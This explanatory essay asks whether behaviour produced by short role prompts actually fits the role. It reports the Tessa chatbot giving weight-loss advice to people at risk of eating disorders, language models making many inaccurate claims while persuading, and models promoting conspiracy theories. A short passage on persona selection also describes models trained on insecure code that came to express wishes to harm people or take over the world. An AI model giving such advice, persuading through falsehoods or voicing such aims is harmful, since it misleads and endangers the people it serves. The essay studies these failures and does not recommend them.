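# Can behaviour that emerges from a short role prompt be trusted to fit the role?

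## What does a short role prompt settle, and what does it leave to the model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, basing each piece on all the text before it. People often direct a model with a role prompt, a short instruction that names a role but says little or nothing about how to carry it out, such as "You are a counsellor", "You are a maths tutor" or "You are an experienced negotiator". The model then behaves in ways the prompt did not specify. Given the counsellor prompt, it may ask how long a trouble has lasted, repeat back what the person has said, or suggest a breathing exercise. A role prompt takes seconds to write and needs no technical skill, but it is less clear whether the resulting behaviour can be trusted, because a model can sound like a counsellor without giving the help that counselling is meant to provide.

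### How a model comes to answer a role prompt

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, the corpus, to predict the next piece of a given stretch of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which treats a model's conversation as the playing of a character, describes the base model's function as predicting what is likely to come next if the text came from the same source as the public text of the internet. Given the words "You are a counsellor", a base model won't necessarily start counselling. It might continue with a scene from a novel or the opening of a careers leaflet. To get a usable conversation, a developer has to set the scene, as in a play, and usually add some sample dialogue for the model to continue.

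Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into a general assistant. Developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which people or another model rate the answers and training makes the better-rated kinds more likely. Nearly every model that people prompt with a role has been through this stage, which is why four words can now set up a role that once required a scene and a sample dialogue.

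A system prompt is text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Role prompts often go there, though a user can type one too. The prompt doesn't change the trained network, so the role disappears when the prompt is removed. Fine-tuning for a role, by contrast, trains the model further on examples of that role, such as a few thousand counselling transcripts, and changes the network's weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

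The models in the cases examined here were not fine-tuned for the role, but they had already been trained extensively as assistants. They therefore had an assistant's habits (courtesy, readiness to answer, perhaps a leaning towards solutions) before they received the role prompt. Some of what looks like a model's version of counselling may be its ordinary manner as an assistant.

### What four words leave open

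Suppose a user tells the counsellor that she has quarrelled with her sister, who "always" ruins family occasions, and that she may stay away from their mother's birthday. The prompt settles that the reply should be one a counsellor might give, but not whether it should ask a question or offer advice, or how long it should be. A human counsellor might let the word "always" pass at a first meeting and question it at the fourth, but the prompt contains no plan for a series of meetings. If the user adds that she has hardly slept for a fortnight and sees little point in anything, the prompt gives the model no threshold for referring her to someone else and names no one to refer her to.

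Even the choice of method stays open. Ting, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AROMA*, a study of support conversations between people and with AI, distinguish kinds of help that a layperson might lump together:

- Counselling, as they define it, relies on reflective listening and open questions, and may draw on cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the thoughts behind a feeling.
- Motivational interviewing uses non-directive questions to bring people to state their own goals.
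- Peer support depends on the supporter's own experience of similar trouble, which a model does not have.

These approaches lead to different replies. A reflective listener would reflect the hurt in the woman's message back to her. A motivational interviewer might ask what going to the party would mean to her, and a cognitive therapist might ask about the occasions her sister did not ruin. Whichever approach the model takes, it is using a self-chosen technique, meaning one that the prompt did not ask for.

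A longer specification settles some of these choices. The example in the table is invented, but a university might write something like it for a student service.

| Choice | Instruction in the longer specification | What still stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask or advise | Ask one open question per reply; advise only when the student requests it | Which question to ask; whether "what would you do?" is a request |
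| Length | At most 80 words | What to leave out |
| When to challenge | Restate a belief and get the student's agreement before questioning it | Which beliefs are worth questioning |
| When to refer | At any mention of self-harm, give the crisis line's number and urge the student to call | Whether a hint counts as a mention |
| Subject limits | No diagnosis, no comment on medication | How to answer a student who asks about stopping her tablets |

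Each instruction narrows the model's choices but still leaves some to the model. Instructions can also conflict, since a proper reply to a student in danger may not fit into 80 words. A specification of any length also doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. Ting and colleagues point out that a role prompt assigns the role once, at the start, and gives no guidance from turn to turn. We can only tell from the conversation itself whether the model still keeps to the table's second column after forty messages.

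### What "emergent" means here

Behaviour that fills these gaps is emergent in the modest sense that nobody wrote it into the prompt or trained the model for this role. The prompt is easy to check, but the training is harder to check because developers rarely publish all their post-training data, which may well include conversations with people in distress.

The word "emerge" is also used in a dispute over whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Critics cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argue that all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look like a jump. The dispute doesn't affect the question here, because a prompt can leave out a technique whether the ability behind it appeared suddenly or gradually.

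The modest sense of "emergent" has precedent. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, record a loose usage that covers everything a model picks up implicitly in pretraining. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to using the term this broadly. They would keep it for cases in which a system reorganises internally, so that a simpler description of the system predicts what it will do. They think "learning" and similar familiar words adequately describe most of what the field calls emergent. That is a fair objection to using the term as an explanation, but here it means only that the behaviour came from neither the prompt nor training for the role.

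### Prescribed role and enacted role

Social scientists have long distinguished what a position calls for from what its holder does. Sarbin and Turner call these expectations and enactment in their encyclopedia article *Role*. Ting and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI, using the terms *prescribed role* and *enacted role*. A prompted model's prescribed role is the one its prompt assigns, and its enacted role is what it observably does, turn by turn.

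Sarbin and Turner divide expectations into actions, like those in a job description, and qualities, such as being warm, sincere or cautious. "You are a counsellor" only names a position, so the model has to supply both the actions and the qualities from its training. The longer specification in the table consists almost entirely of actions, while "You are a warm, patient counsellor" would add only qualities. People who take up a position usually get more help than this, because they go through an induction and then learn from other people's reactions when they are getting it wrong.

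The borrowing from role theory has limits. *Role Theory*, another encyclopedia article, warns that different authors use "role" to mean a position, the behaviour that goes with it, or the expectations. It adds that much of the theory presumes a thoughtful, aware participant. For language models, the two terms are needed only to compare an instruction with a transcript, and that comparison does not require this presumption.

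### Sounding right and doing right

A model's behaviour can match its assigned role in two ways. A surface match means that the output has the vocabulary, tone and form people associate with the role. A functional match means that the behaviour achieves the role's purpose within the role's limits.

Sarbin and Turner recount experiments from 1959 in which the psychologist Martin Orne had people pretend to be under hypnosis and try to deceive an expert. Their behaviour was indistinguishable from that of subjects who had gone through the usual hypnotic procedure. Sarbin inferred that hypnosis may itself be a kind of role enactment, but the result also shows that an observer can conclude little from a convincing performance about what lies beneath it.

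Sometimes the answer that fits the role is also correct. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* gives the example of a model playing a knowledgeable assistant that is asked "What is the capital of France?" The best way to stay in character is to give the correct answer, "Paris", because the training data states that fact many times in places where accuracy matters. The paper also describes a hypothetical model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and which still names France as world champions. It would sound just as confident, so only someone who knew the result could tell that the answer was wrong.

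Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered on its website, is a higher-stakes case of behaviour that didn't fit the role. Ting and colleagues present it as a collapse of roles, in which a supportive companion for people coping with eating disorders acted as a weight-loss coach. But neither the researchers who built Tessa nor the press reports on its failure describe a role prompt, and the way it was built affects what the case can show.

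Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe the original chatbot as a rule-based program, with replies that people had written in advance. It delivered an introduction and eight sessions to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder, and screening excluded anyone who already seemed to have one. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA similarly offered Tessa from February 2022 to visitors at risk, but not to people deemed to have a disorder. Tessa was therefore meant for prevention, which is narrower than the support that Ting and colleagues describe. The newspaper also reports that researchers had tested the program in a clinical trial and considered it effective after a six-month follow-up.

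This version of Tessa was the opposite of a four-word prompt, because its designers had written every sentence, and it still made mistakes. Chan and colleagues reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and found that the most common problem was that users gave replies nobody had anticipated. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa's scripted reply was that it was awesome that she could recall a moment of confidence. The warmth suited the role, but the reply praised what the program was meant to prevent. The team replaced much of the praise with neutral wording and used software that detected the tone of a message to select a fitting reply. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that this software means Tessa was never truly rule-based,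 and they cite similar misplaced praise as evidence. Chan and colleagues, however, describe the praise as a standard scripted reply and the tone detector as part of the fix. The mistake therefore seems to have come from the scripting, which is a reason to want a model that can respond to what its designers did not foresee.

In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that could generate new replies. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass considered the change part of its contract, while NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the organisation about it. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000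 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

The answers looked acceptable in many ways. The figures were moderate, and Cass's chief executive told The Wall Street Journal that the generated answers carried disclaimers and that the bot had recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Maxwell herself acknowledged that the advice might sound benign to a general listener, but said that the focus on weight loss feeds the illness in someone with an eating disorder. The same answers might have been acceptable in a general wellness service, so whether they fit the role depended on who was reading them.

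The case illustrates the gap between surface and function, but it does not show how often a role-prompted model would fall into that gap. Even the source of the bad advice is not always clear. After an earlier complaint, in October 2022, that Tessa was urging "healthy" snacks, Cass attributed the wording to prewritten text, but the psychologist who had helped lead the original team denied that her team had written it. By May 2023, visitors to the website were no longer talking to the scripted chatbot that the trial had tested. Sharp and colleagues draw the more general lesson that findings about a rule-based chatbot do not carry over to a generative one, nor do findings about one version of the software carry over to the next.

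### Three questions of trust

Trust in a role-prompted model depends on whether it picks suitable techniques, carries them out well, and keeps to the limits of the role. Succeeding at one does not guarantee the others. A model with the counsellor prompt might pick reflective listening, which suits the role, but do it badly, repeating each sentence with the words rearranged. Or it might reflect skilfully but overstep the role by continuing to do so after the woman moves from talking about her mother's birthday to talking about not wanting to live.

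## Which techniques does a model choose for itself, and do they work?

Persuasion is a good place to look for self-chosen techniques because researchers have counted the techniques models use and measured whether listeners change their minds. But they have mostly done this in separate studies, with different models and prompts, so the counts alone don't show whether the chosen techniques work.

### What models do when nobody asks them to persuade

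In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in conversations where the user only wanted information or advice. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work. They turned each post into a one-sentence question, such as why gluten intolerance is becoming more common when people have eaten bread for millennia.

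A language model then wrote the user's side of each conversation in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting, asking for facts or telling anecdotes. One of five models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3) wrote the replies under a separate prompt. Combining 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two sets of instructions gave 6,000 conversations. The replying model was told to persuade in half of them and chose its own approach in the other 3,000.

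The instruction for those 3,000 was to "generate the next response AI would make" in a given format. That is about as short as a role prompt can be, and the only role it names is "AI". The replies are probably close to the general assistant manner that post-training produces, but they may partly reflect a model's idea of how an AI talks, since the model was continuing a transcript and not answering a person.

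Another model labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40, and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common was logical appeal, or reasoning step by step towards a conclusion, followed by framing, or presenting facts in a particular light. The table also shows reflective thinking, where the model prompts the user to examine their own reasons, usually with a question.

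| Technique | Models, minimal instruction | Models, told to persuade | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | about 53% | about 5% |
| Reflective thinking | about 21% | 3.7% | about 3% |

(The approximate figures come from adding or subtracting the differences that Poungpeth and colleagues report.)

The models' choice of techniques depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, against 19.6% overall, and logical appeals were much less common there than in the other three subjects. The choice also varied by model. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11.1 percentage points more often than average, and Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9.2 points more often. The user's style mattered less. Models offered more encouragement and affirmation when the user vented,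 but logical appeal was the most common technique whether the user argued, vented or asked for facts.

For comparison, the researchers labelled 372 highly upvoted comments that people wrote under the same posts. Only 63.4% of these contained any technique from the list. People appealed to negative emotions 10.3 points more often than the models did, and used the testimony of non-experts 7.8 points more often. These differences might suggest that the techniques don't come directly from human writing, although Reddit is only a small part of what models learn from.

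The models became more assertive when told to persuade. They used more logic and much more framing, and they almost stopped inviting users to think for themselves. But the instruction began by telling the model that it was "an expert in the field of simplifying complex information", and an expert explainer might well use more step-by-step reasoning even when it isn't trying to persuade anyone. The experiment can't separate the effect of that role from the effect of the goal of persuading.

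### How much of this is persuasion?

The near-universal rate of persuasion depends on what the labelling model counted as persuasion. One worked example in its instructions is a reply explaining that nicotine patches help smokers by supplying a lower dose, which weans the body off nicotine gradually. The reply is labelled a logical appeal because the speaker explains the reasoning step by step. By that standard, a clear answer to the question about gluten is also persuasion. The results are consistent with explanations being counted this way, since the rate of logical appeal was highest, at 82.0%, in the section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. The instructions allowed the labelling model to find no technique, but all three worked examples contained at least one.

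The labels were also rough. The researchers assigned them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models under study, and tested it on 53 replies that two experts had labelled by hand. Its accuracy was 98.1%, but its precision was only 58.3%, which means that roughly four in ten of its labels matched neither expert's. On Reddit comments its accuracy fell to 73.3%, so some of the difference between models and people, which is the study's main comparison, may come from techniques that it missed in human writing.

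The conversations also had no real users. A model determined how the user would respond and when the user had heard enough, and nobody measured whether the messages changed anyone's mind. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message can use a technique without being persuasive.

Comparisons among the models' own replies are more reliable, because the same model labelled similar text on both sides. The models were more encouraging in conversations about mental health, and the increase is too large to dismiss as labelling noise. This suggests that models adjust their manner to the subject even when the prompt names no role beyond "AI". The researchers worry that such encouragement could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help, even though it may sound right in the conversation.

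### Do models pick the techniques that work?

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the techniques models chose with those that succeeded. One model tried to convince another of something false, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). The attempt succeeded if the second model then gave the false answer. The study used three small models with public weights (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Falcon-3-7B) and the larger GPT-4o.

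When the models could choose their own strategies, they relied mostly on a few. GPT-4o sorted the messages by type and classed 71% of LLaMA's as well-structured argument. Qwen and Falcon used a wider range of strategies, but both used flattery most often, in 26% and 29% of their messages respectively.

The researchers then instructed each model to use a given strategy, with the same model as the listener. In all four models, flattery did worse than no strategy, while clear, rhythmic and memorable language, which they call the fluency effect, did better. Yet LLaMA had chosen the fluency effect in under 2% of its messages, and Falcon, which chose it most, in about 13%. How often a model uses a technique is therefore poor evidence that the technique works.

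Ju and colleagues next tried to train the models to choose better. For each false claim, they paired a message that had convinced the listener with one that had failed, and trained the model to make the successful kind more likely. The models then used a wider range of strategies, though in some cases the change was small. Falcon's use of flattery fell from 566 of 1,919 messages to 343, but LLaMA's use of structured argument fell only from 1,357 to 1,295.

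The paper's abstract describes a significant improvement in persuasion, but the result most relevant to techniques the model chooses for itself is weaker. The table gives this result as the success rate when the prompt prescribed no strategy.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 28.97% | 30.22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.35% | 40.75% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 68.06% | 69.62% |

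When the models chose their own strategies, two improved by less than two points and the third got worse. The larger gains came when the prompt named a strategy, as when LLaMA's success with flattery rose from 20.8% to 33.5%. Even then, Qwen did worse after training with seven of the eleven strategies. The experiment is decent evidence that these models chose poorly, but much weaker evidence that a wider range of strategies made them more persuasive. We can also learn little about people from it, since a small language model may be persuaded by repetition or rhythm for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

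### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that a model can change human minds. The 2,190 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, in conversations that averaged 8.4 minutes. The model argued against the theory with some participants and discussed a neutral subject with the rest, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

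The researchers prompted the model to "very effectively persuade" people to give up the belief. They also gave it the participant's reasons and rating, and directed it to use simple language and respond to the specific evidence the person had raised. This was more guidance than a bare role prompt gives, but the model still had to decide which facts to use, in what order, and how warmly to present them.

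Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%. It fell 16.8 points further than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points further in the second. Just over a quarter of those who argued with the model in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers followed up with these participants after ten days and two months and found no significant return of the belief. Participants in the first experiment also became slightly less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered.

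A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a set of representative conversations, and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The model did not significantly reduce belief in these. This is encouraging, but the estimate is very imprecise because such cases made up only 1.2% of the total.

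The experiments could not show why people changed their minds. Someone who spends eight minutes with a patient, polite partner might respond to its facts or to its manner. Costello and colleagues analysed the transcripts and concluded that factual argument was central, but acknowledged that every conversation mixed argument with social cues. They also left open whether the same approach would persuade people of falsehoods.

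In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared debunking, in which a model argues against a conspiracy theory, with "bunking", in which it argues for one. They found that people are not inherently less susceptible to a model that misleads them than to one that informs them.

Debunking had some advantages over bunking. It produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of bunking. Debunking also considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while bunking had little effect on them. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, and an instruction to give only accurate information sharply reduced the other models' ability to do so. The persuasive ability that worked so well in 2024 can therefore be used for either purpose, and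 how a model uses it depends heavily on the prompt and the developer's training.

### Which instructions make a model more persuasive?

To find out which technique works, researchers need to vary the technique and keep the rest of the conversation as constant as they can. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a stated position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

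Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could, so it had to find its own technique. Six others prescribed an approach:

- giving facts and evidence
- telling stories
- showing that other people agree
- appealing to the listener's moral values
- borrowing the rhetoric of parliamentary debate
- "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before offering any argument

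The last, which the researchers called "mega", described all of these approaches and let the model use any or none of them.

The basic prompt, which let the model choose its own technique, moved opinion by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale. This was significantly more than the prompts for moral appeals and deep canvassing, two well-regarded techniques from political psychology. But the information prompt moved opinion 2.29 points more than the basic prompt, a 27% improvement, so the model did not find the best technique available when it chose for itself.

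The mega prompt is a more direct test of how well models choose. It offered them the full range of strategies, including the information strategy, so a model with good judgement could have matched the information prompt by picking that strategy each time. But the mega prompt worked less well than the information prompt, which told models to use facts. It can't have gained more than 1.37 points over the basic prompt, because that was the gain of the second-best of the eight prompts.

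Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional opinion change. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. These percentages describe differences between conditions, not the share of any one person's change of mind due to facts. They are also associations, and a prompt that calls for facts may change the length and structure of a reply as well, so the count could partly reflect those changes.

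In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the participant, or training them to use it, added only 0.43 points on average, although Costello and colleagues had thought that tailoring arguments to the individual was one of a language model's advantages. Even without that information, a model can tailor its arguments somewhat by responding to what the person says.

The developer's post-training had a larger effect on persuasiveness than the choice of prompt. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. A company that tests a short prompt on one version of a model could therefore find the model considerably more persuasive after an update, even with the same prompt.

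The gains came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professionals. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its claims under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell under the information prompt, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older one.

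The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one version of Llama to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

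### Trials against expert persuaders

If models are persuasive because of volume, they should have an advantage even over skilled people, who type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a model. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

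The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Opinion change (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

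The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They afterwards made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results show how well models carry out a persuasive technique chosen for them, not whether they choose techniques better than experts do. For the experiments on political opinion, the researchers prompted every model to use the information strategy that had performed best in the 2025 study. The models were ordinary commercial ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper describes no additional training for persuasion.

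When the researchers limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed, those models lost their lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

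The limit cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants rated the slower, briefer models about 12 points lower on both the strength of their arguments and how much they had taught. Ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment fell by roughly half as much. Together with the 2025 results, this suggests that facts contribute more than rapport does. People who tried to persuade through stories, values or careful listening also did no better than people who relied on facts.

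The condition changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which of them matters most. It does rule out the explanation that the models won because they were better at judging which argument would move a particular listener, since some of their lead should then have survived in shorter messages.

A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. The researchers again prescribed the technique, which was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

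Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about politics. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants who had talked about the charity got a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. Hackenburg and colleagues had found in 2025 that roughly 40% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. The conspiracy experiment looks unusual by comparison, because its effect had not diminished after two months. The studies differ in subject, model and country, so it's hard to say why.

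### When a technique works but does not suit the role

All the experiments with people scored the model by how far it persuaded the listener. That suits a campaigner or a fundraiser, whose role is mostly to persuade. But someone who asks an adviser whether to move a pension needs accurate information and help weighing it, and the advice may have gone well even if their opinion doesn't change.

Measuring persuasion doesn't distinguish between these jobs. In the experiments by Ju and colleagues, success meant that the listener accepted a falsehood, and a model that promotes a conspiracy theory can also score well. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, each lasting several minutes, and about 38% of the claims, or nine or ten per conversation, were inaccurate. Under the other prompts it made fewer than ten claims, of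 which about two would have been inaccurate. The information prompt persuaded people better, but it would be a bad choice for an adviser using that model.

Listeners are unlikely to notice inaccurate claims. In the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with participants' sense of having learned a lot as accurate claims were. A company that judged its AI adviser by how satisfied customers were, or how informative they found it, would probably miss these errors. In the terms used earlier, the conversation would have a surface match with the role of adviser but not a functional match.

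In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, 127 of 128 claims were true even though the prompt asked for persuasion, which is a fair objection to this pessimism. But the model was arguing against theories that were mostly false, so accurate evidence was readily available. In the political experiments, the researchers assigned the model a position, and it had to support that position whatever the evidence. A deployed adviser could be in either situation, but one that must steer customers towards its owner's products has a conclusion to defend, much like the models in the political experiments.

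Accuracy and persuasion don't have to conflict. Llama was no more persuasive when it fabricated information, and in the 2026 trials some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. The instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the case for conspiracies, which suggests that one added sentence can set a limit that the name of a role doesn't.

However, such a sentence would cover only part of what an adviser owes a client. When Poungpeth and colleagues told models to persuade, the share of replies that invited users to reflect fell from about a fifth to under 4%, and a reply can be entirely accurate without such an invitation. A model could also give a client thirty true facts about a pension transfer, all in favour of it. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, though the client's opinion might shift a long way. Someone would have to know what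 the model had left out to see that the advice was poor.

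## Do the techniques come from the text the model was trained on?

A model that uses logical argument or encouragement without being asked to may have learned these techniques in pretraining, from the large amount of writing by and about counsellors, tutors and salespeople. Or its developer may have taught it them later, while turning the model into an assistant. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a short role prompt, because the quality of a technique learned from text is limited by how well that text represents the job.

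### How a prompt points to a speaker

To predict text well, a model needs some idea of who is speaking. The unfinished sentence "I understand this is difficult, but you must" might continue with "talk to her" in an advice column, and with "leave the property by 1 March" in a letter from a landlord's solicitor. A model that uses context to work out what kind of text it is in will make fewer errors, so training strengthens whatever in the network does this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

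A role prompt is another clue of this kind. After "You are a counsellor", the likely continuations resemble what counsellors say in the training text. The model's weights hold only regularities learned in training, and the prompt affects which of them shape the reply. The model doesn't look up any documents as it replies.

A simple formula expresses the idea:

P(technique | prompt) = Σ P(technique | source) × P(source | prompt)

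The left-hand side is the probability that the model uses a technique, given the prompt. For each kind of text the prompt might belong to, the right-hand side multiplies how often the technique appears in that kind of text by how strongly the prompt points to that kind, then adds up the results (Σ). The example technique in the table is advice-giving, and all the numbers are invented.

| Kind of source | How strongly the prompt points to it | How often it contains advice | Product |
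|---|---|---|---|
| Advice columns | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Self-help books | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Session transcripts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.70 |

With these numbers the model gives advice 70% of the time, although the counsellors in the transcripts do so only 10% of the time.

The weight a prompt gives each source depends partly on how common that kind of text is. Counselling sessions are confidential, so few transcripts reach the public internet, whereas newspapers publish their advice columns. A low weight for transcripts would therefore reflect what people publish rather than what counsellors consider good practice. A different prompt can change the weights. If the opening "Transcript of a session with an experienced counsellor" changed them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the model would give advice only 23% of the time, without further training.

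The formula simplifies a good deal. A real model doesn't sort text into three bins, and the prompt may affect the technique in ways other than pointing to a source. The terms are also hard to measure, because counting how often a model gives advice yields only the total. If post-training had taught a model to give advice in 70% of its replies, whatever the corpus contained, the total would be the same.

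### The model as an actor

*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, by Murray Shanahan and two co-authors, describes a model as keeping open a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one when a conversation begins. On this account, the range narrows as the conversation continues.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object first, but a model need not have chosen one. If the user regenerates the model's final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

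A counsellor prompt would work in a similar way. Before the first reply, the model could continue as a brisk adviser or as a patient listener. Once it has offered five tips, it is more likely to offer others, because the conversation now contains a counsellor who gives tips.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, propose a "persona selection model" that also covers post-training. A persona is a consistent pattern of traits, values and style that a model can express in text. In their account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then draws out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. They credit the general idea to others, including Shanahan and his co-authors.

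Some of their best evidence comes from experiments that trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Writing insecure code has little in common with wanting these things, except that someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The side effect disappeared when the requests openly asked for insecure code, as we would expect if the training had taught the models something about the character they were playing.

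Other evidence is more anecdotal. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A developer would have little reason to train a model to write this, but it makes sense if the model learned how shopkeepers talk from text about human shopkeepers.

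Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to finish it. The model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the one that led to the harmful task 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model it was trained from typically gave the two results about equally often. The post-trained model was writing the user's words, so post-training had affected more than the text it writes as the Assistant.

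Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found features (patterns of internal activity that represent a concept) that exist only after post-training. These were a small minority, under 1% in one study, and often related to behaviour such as refusing a request. But they point out that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much is inherited. Marks and colleagues expect that post-training could teach more from scratch as developers spend more on it, though their impression is that the account held up through 2025, when such spending rose substantially.

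### Choosing a persona and carrying it out

A model can choose a suitable persona and still play it badly. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, express this in a formula much like the one above. They suppose that the prompt and the task together lead the model into an internal state, z, which represents the persona as it applies to that task. The state then shapes the whole reply:

P(reply | task, prompt) = ∫ P(reply | task, z) × P(z | task, prompt) dz

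The integral (∫) sums over a continuous range of states. Zhang and colleagues call the step from prompt and task to a state "persona selection" and the step from the state to a reply "persona realization".

If the woman who has quarrelled with her sister needs a listener, a model that answers as an advice columnist makes an error of selection, and one that listens clumsily makes an error of realisation. Marks and colleagues give the related example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the correct boiling point.

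Zhang and colleagues' framework assumes, without demonstrating it, that a prompt affects only selection. If that's right, a model that lacks the skill to listen well won't gain it from a better description of a good listener.

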